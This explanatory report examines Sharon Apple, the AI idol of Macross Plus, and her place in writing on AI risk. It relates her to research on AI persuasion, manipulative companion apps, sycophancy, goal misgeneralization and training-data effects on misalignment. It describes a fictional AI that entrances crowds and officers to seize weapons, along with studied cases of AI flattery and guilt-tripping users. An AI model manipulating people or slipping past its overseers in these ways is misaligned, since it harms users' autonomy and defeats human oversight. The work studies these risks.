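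Cormack's survey of AI in anime gives Sharon one sentence, which calls her "insane" and hardly a poster girl for harmless AI. The survey begins with HAL, Skynet and *The Matrix* as Hollywood's idea of AI, then goes through anime from *Astro Boy* in 1963 to *The Orbital Children* in 2022 to show that Japanese AI is often friendlier. Cormack gives more room to *Beatless*, whose androids are designed to be attractive so that they can "hack" people into buying things or following instructions, and to *Vivy*, whose android singer exists to make people happy. Sharon has something in common with both, but Cormack does not compare them.

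The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, issued in 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, summarises four workshops with more than 150 experts. It covers the English-speaking West, especially Britain, so it does not mention *Macross Plus*. A short passage on future research gives *Astro Boy*, *Tetsujin 28* and the robot cat Doraemon as examples of Japanese fiction.

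Two long online lists of AI films include *Ghost in the Shell* but not *Macross Plus*. One, a table of several hundred films, also includes *Robotech: The Movie* (1986), which an American company made by re-editing the first part of *Megazone 23* and changing its plot. Its entry has only a question mark for the AI's role in the story. The other list includes the virtual singer Yuna, from a 2017 *Sword Art Online* film, so it does not exclude AI idols.

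HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* are on all three popular lists of AI villains checked for Sharon: No Film School's ten, the five in Digital Trends' *Science fiction's 5 most haunting A.I. villains, ranked*, and the twelve in Gizmodo's *12 Computers Who Are Complete Bastards*. Sharon is on none of them, and neither is the Puppet Master or any other AI from Japan. Lists this short leave out nearly every AI villain, and the Digital Trends writer admits that the list could have been ten times as long. Still, the absence of Japanese characters from all 27 places suggests that the compilers gave little attention to Japanese fiction.

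Sharon's omission from a survey can also mean very little. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*, which covers the theme mostly in novels and short stories, names dozens of fictional machines but leaves out both Sharon and HAL.

The philosopher Stephen Cave and others edited two academic books, *AI Narratives* (2020) and *Imagining AI* (2023), which are listed on *Stephen Cave*, his author page at the publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe. The books have not been checked for mentions of Sharon Apple, so they should not count as evidence either way.

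### Her place among the hopes and fears

Cave also worked on the best-known scheme for sorting stories about AI. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and arranged what they found in four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to the fear that shadows it:

- People hope that AI will let them live much longer (immortality), and fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity).
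- They hope for a life free of work (ease), and fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence).
- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification), and fear that humans will become redundant to each other (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance), and fear that AI will turn against them (uprising).

In each pair, the hope dominates as long as people feel that they control the machine, and the fear replaces it when they lose control. The paper's reference list includes *Westworld*, *Her* and two *Terminator* films but no anime. But it is much shorter than the list of 300 works, so it does not show whether *Macross Plus* was among them.

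Sharon's place in the scheme is a matter of interpretation, and the placements here are not Cave and Dihal's. HAL and Skynet clearly belong under uprising. The Puppet Master fits the first pair best, since it offers Kusanagi a larger existence and she asks what guarantee she has that she will still be herself. The Ghost X-9 represents obsolescence, at least for the pilots.

Sharon belongs mainly under gratification and alienation. She gives concertgoers exactly the feelings they came for, until they have no use for anything or anyone else. She would also replace Myung in Isamu's life with a voice that offers him only excitement. But she commits an uprising as well, gaining control of the weapons by gratifying the people in charge of them. Cave and Dihal place gratification and uprising in separate pairs, but in *Macross Plus* gratification leads to uprising.

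### Why so many lists leave her out

Language is the most likely explanation for Sharon Apple's absence from the popular lists. They include no anime at all, not even the Puppet Master from *Ghost in the Shell*, which is far better known abroad than *Macross Plus*. The Royal Society's report describes how the same kinds of examples keep being repeated. Film companies finance what resembles earlier successes, and British news editors use pictures of the Terminator for stories about AI safety. The public seems to think of the same examples. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people interact with computers, cites interviews with 22 people who attended a Go match between a human and a machine. Asked what AI made them think of, most described science fiction films, and their examples included Skynet, HAL, *The Matrix* and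 Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film.

But language cannot explain why the two long film lists include the Puppet Master and leave out Sharon. The video format is a weak explanation. *Macross Plus* began as four episodes for home viewing, but it also exists as a film, and one of those lists includes television films and other anime made for video, such as *Giant Robo*. The popular lists are even broader. No Film School's includes two video games and a short story, and Gizmodo's includes a villain from a *Batman* cartoon.

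Distribution probably mattered more than format. *Ghost in the Shell* reached British cinemas within three weeks of its Japanese release and American ones the following March, while *Macross Plus* came out in the West on tape and was later hard to buy. People who compile lists of AI films are more likely to remember a film that played in cinemas and got newspaper reviews.

Sharon's way of doing harm may also make her harder to remember as a rogue AI. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) observes that most screen stories about AI going wrong follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. Sharon never tries to do that. But the same paper includes *Her* (2013), in which AI assistants have intimate relationships with their users, and No Film School's second-ranked AI is Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* who escapes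 by making a man fall for her, so seduction clearly doesn't rule an AI out. Sharon also has a warship and a killer drone, which make her a more traditional menace as well.

She is also an awkward example for writers who do look at Japan, because they tend to use it as a contrast with Hollywood. The Royal Society's report contrasts the Terminator, the figure most often used for AI in Britain, with the podgy and friendly Doraemon, and Cormack wrote an essay on how benign anime's machines can be. A Japanese AI who enslaves her audience doesn't fit that contrast, which may be why Cormack mentions her only briefly.

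## Sharon Apple in writing on AI manipulation and misalignment

Writers on AI safety have hardly used Sharon Apple. No research paper or newsletter appears to base an argument about AI risk on her, nor does any post on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in the field publish and debate. Anime critics, reference writers and fans do connect her with real AI, mostly in a sentence or two. The closest thing to a safety argument drawn from Macross is about the alien Zentradi and doesn't mention her.

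### Who has used Macross to talk about AI

Trevor Hill-Hand makes that argument in *The Three Warnings of the Zentradi*, a LessWrong post that probably dates from late 2024. It retells how an ancient civilisation, the Protoculture, created the Zentradi as soldiers and kept removing whatever made them worse at fighting. The Protoculture removed friendships first, then culture, and finally the ability to question an order, and each step looked reasonable to the people taking it.

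Hill-Hand draws three warnings from this. The makers of a powerful system may lose control of it, its benefits may go to very few people, and even those who survive in comfort may no longer be able to choose what to live for. The post also uses "kayfabe", a wrestling term for a pretence that everyone keeps up, to describe ethics guidelines and oversight boards that keep meeting while competition determines what companies build.

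Hill-Hand calls the post background notes for a piece of fan fiction and asks readers not to take it seriously as an argument about the real world. It drew little response, and about ten months later Hill-Hand's profile page showed 13 points and one comment for it. Sharon would have suited the passage on oversight at least as well as the Zentradi do, since the officers of the Macross keep all their formal authority while she has them in a trance.

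In the press, Luke Plunkett's 2025 essay for Aftermath comes closer to a policy argument about Sharon herself. It points out that the law in *Macross Plus* already bans the more powerful kinds of AI, and that men in power get around it because they are convinced of the technology's potential. This fits the Ghost X-9, which the high command built in secret, better than it fits Sharon, whose chip was one engineer's doing. Still, the essay raises a problem of enforcement that most rogue-AI stories don't, because the AIs in those stories are legal.

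An undated guide to the series at SFcrowsnest, a science fiction site run by the novelist Stephen Hunt, says that Sharon has become more relevant as "synthetic performers and algorithmic intimacy" reach people's inboxes. The guide doesn't define algorithmic intimacy, which presumably means a feeling of closeness that software produces by learning what a person responds to. Neither the guide nor the SF Encyclopedia entry discusses how to make such systems safer.

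On the Macross World fan forum, Saruta2 posted a story about Sharon written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Saruta2 had been discussing with the model whether 2040 was a realistic date for an AI that tunes itself to people's emotions, and thought it surprisingly realistic. The model then proposed the story. Saruta2 posted it unedited, noting that it overused the word "containment" in the manner of the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction project. The story is fan fiction, and nobody presented it as research.

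Fans who bring up *Macross Plus* in response to news about weapons tend to mean its drone, the Ghost, rather than Sharon. In July 2010, pictures of a new British unmanned jet immediately reminded thedragon (2010), a member of Anime News Network's forum, of the Ghost. A commenter under *The US Air Force wants $5.8 billion*, a news item about a plan for 1,000 AI-driven combat aircraft, recommended the series to other readers.

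Sharon Apple's absence from the safety literature may be part of a wider neglect of the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his own statue. Nina Beguš observes in *Experimental Narratives* (2023) that discussions of AI's risks have largely disregarded the myth. Yet people who build humanlike AI, including Eugenia Kuyda of the companion app Replika, have said that fiction inspired them. *Macross Plus* is a Pygmalion story in which the creation also falls in love, and researchers who overlook the myth would have little reason to notice this version of it.

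### Measured persuasion and the trance

The comparisons from here on between Sharon and research on manipulation or misalignment are this report's own, and the researchers cited were writing about other systems.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* that a long relationship with an AI changes what a person wants, so the person's preferences can't be the only standard for judging the AI. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean that an AI behaves well within the relationship it forms with its user, while each influences the other.

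Kirk and colleagues worry most about what they call social reward hacking. A companion app trained to keep conversations going may learn that flattery, or a show of distress when the user wants to leave, keeps people talking. It may then use these tactics even when they make the user's life worse. Kirk and colleagues compare the short-term rewards with three needs that psychologists consider basic: feeling competent, acting by one's own choice, and having close relationships.

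Sharon's concerts resemble this even before the chip is installed. Her handlers rely on readings from the fans' wristbands, and nobody measures whether the fans are better off. The resemblance becomes disturbing after the chip is installed, because an entranced crowd would give her perfect scores. However, Kirk and colleagues are concerned with relationships that develop over time between an AI and one person, and Sharon does not know her fans individually. Her pursuit of Isamu is closer to what they describe, since she has Myung's feelings about him.

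Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) takes the threat seriously but gives good reasons to doubt anything like Sharon's trance. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should still work on a stranger in a short time. Political canvassing seems to have very small effects. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop mind control and had little success.

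Barnes thinks AI could increase the amount of time available for persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but a human persuader can spend hours with only a few people, while an AI companion could do so with everybody. Barnes also notes that companies can cheaply train AI to persuade, because it is easy to ask people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats.

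Barnes's test for strong persuasion was whether someone who had been told that an AI might be lying, and who talked with it for as long as they liked, would have an even chance of coming away trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance that an AI companion as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers" and judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the standard threat from misaligned AI.

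Barnes argues that a persuader does not have to change anyone permanently, as long as people come back before the effect wears off. This makes Sharon a little less far-fetched, because pop stars already have audiences who keep coming back.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since measured how conversation with an AI affects people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports their three experiments, which covered 707 issues and involved 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment groups then talked, typically for about nine minutes, with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them.

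Compared with control groups, the average version of the treatment moved opinion by 9.4 points. A version that combined the most effective methods moved it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In follow-ups a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

These are big effects for nine minutes of text, and OpenAI and its rivals have since replaced the models that produced them with stronger ones. The effects are still far weaker than Sharon's in Macross City, where all her listeners simultaneously lose the ability to act on their own judgement. A participant who moves 16 points on a scale has changed an opinion somewhat and can close the window at any time.

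Sharon's method is also different. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, many of them false in the most persuasive version, and tailoring the message to the individual added little. Sharon works through music, presence and a bond her fans already feel, and makes no claims. An experiment on political arguments with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show how persuasive these would be.

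Companion apps are a better place to look for Sharon's kind of influence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, neediness or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. But people kept chatting out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, unlike Sharon's blissful crowd.

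Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. The survey used a broad definition of "AI companion", and its figures measure use, not dependence or harm.

Music today is much less like the series. Anyone can produce a computer-generated singer, but hardly any of these singers have an audience. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that about a third of new music uploads are synthetic, but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. Streaming platforms expect that this may not last.

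Sharon's other step, from winning people over to controlling their machines, has a milder parallel in everyday life. *The Problem with the Ultimate Trust Meta's Adorable AI Demands* (Bailo and Nicholls, 2026) discusses Muse, a personal agent with a cute animated character that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse can send emails, order groceries and book travel for its users, and it reached the top of the app charts within days. While Sharon has to entrance a warship's crew to get at its weapons, Muse's users give it access themselves because it is useful and, quite possibly, because it is adorable. That doesn't make Muse a rogue AI, but it suggests that an AI could gain a lot of access through charm without overriding anyone's will.

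### A copied desire as a case of misalignment

Paul Christiano, who led early work on aligning language models at OpenAI, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By that definition, Sharon is aligned with her producers at the start, even while they use her to influence the fans. After the chip is installed, she is aligned with nobody. She comes closest to being aligned with Myung, since she pursues something Myung wants, but in a way that horrifies Myung.

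The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a system that optimises for only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values. Sharon's present to Isamu fits that pattern, since she maximises the thrill without regard for his survival.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues produced a much simpler failure of this sort. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end, as skilfully as before. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the conditions of its training. Similarly, what Sharon took from Myung did no harm while Myung was there to restrain it.

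Anime Diet's *20 Years of Macross Plus* argues that Sharon isn't really to blame because she had "such a broken sample of a mind to work with." Sharon copied Myung at an unhappy time, so the sample was both small and unrepresentative.

Real developers have had trouble with poor samples of what people want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Barnes had warned in 2021 that training on naive customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. Sharon's wristbands collect the same kind of feedback from her audience.

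However, Sharon's emotions are copied from one unhappy woman's feelings for one man, while current language models learn from the writing of millions of people, which is full of caution and second thoughts as well as desire. If such a model acts without restraint, its developers may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the restraint it learned may not carry over to a new situation. The developers are unlikely to have forgotten to include restraint.

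The chip is an even worse guide, because it makes Sharon dangerous all at once. Present systems go wrong through ordinary, approved training, often gradually, and people can recognize this without settling whether the systems are conscious. A viewer who took the chip literally might look for a saboteur or a moment of awakening and miss a fault that had been growing for months.

One line of research does show a small intervention having a surprisingly broad effect. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, the alignment researcher Owain Evans discusses how small changes to training data gave models awful personalities. The models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's cabinet to an imaginary dinner party, and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill the infant Einstein. Sharon also goes from acceptable to alarming after a modest change, but she becomes single-minded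 rather than generally nasty, and Evans's team made their changes deliberately to study the effects.

Perhaps the most realistic mistake in *Macross Plus* is a mundane failure to test. Someone makes a major change to a system known to have powerful effects on people, and the system then performs to a packed city beside a working warship.

### Whether such stories help

Max Harms, who has written a novel about China and advanced AI, thinks fiction can make governments act. Harms recounts that in 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and its AI nearly starts a world war. Reagan asked for a security review and learned that the problem was much worse than he had thought, and new policies on hacking followed. It is a good example, but officials acted on the teenager's hacking methods, which they could check against real computers, and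 not on the AI.

Fiction can also shape what engineers try to build, even when it is meant as a warning. The Conversation's *ChatGPT and the movie Her are just the latest example* describes a "sci-fi feedback loop" in which technology inspires stories and the stories inspire more technology. Jules Verne and H. G. Wells influenced the rocket pioneers, whose V-2 became the model for the spaceship in *Destination Moon* (1950). Such films helped win public support for spending on space.

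Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI alignment, argued against using fiction as evidence in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), an essay well known on LessWrong. An author invents the events of a story, so they are not evidence of what would happen, yet people who have seen *The Terminator* argue as if its events were real. Even someone who rejects the film's scenario may start from it and adjust too little. The essay may help explain why LessWrong's writers have not discussed Sharon, since they learned early to distrust examples from fiction.

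The research group AI Impacts takes a middle position in *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which collects stories that its compilers consider plausible or "correctly evocative" and rates them partly on realism and partly on whether they evoke a specific useful intuition. Sharon would score badly on realism, but she makes it easy to imagine an AI that gets past its overseers by being loved. That intuition is useful as long as nobody uses her to estimate how likely such an AI is.

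A newer objection is that language models might learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the many stories in their training text about AIs turning on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened both effects but did not remove them.

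This is direct evidence that writing about AI can affect how AI behaves, but it does not show that *Macross Plus* has done any harm. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and they chose between answers to written scenarios rather than acting in the world. The researchers also generated the extra documents for the study and added them in bulk, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of any single film or series. It is also not a strong reason to suppress stories about dangerous AI, since adding accounts of AI behaving well had a large effect.
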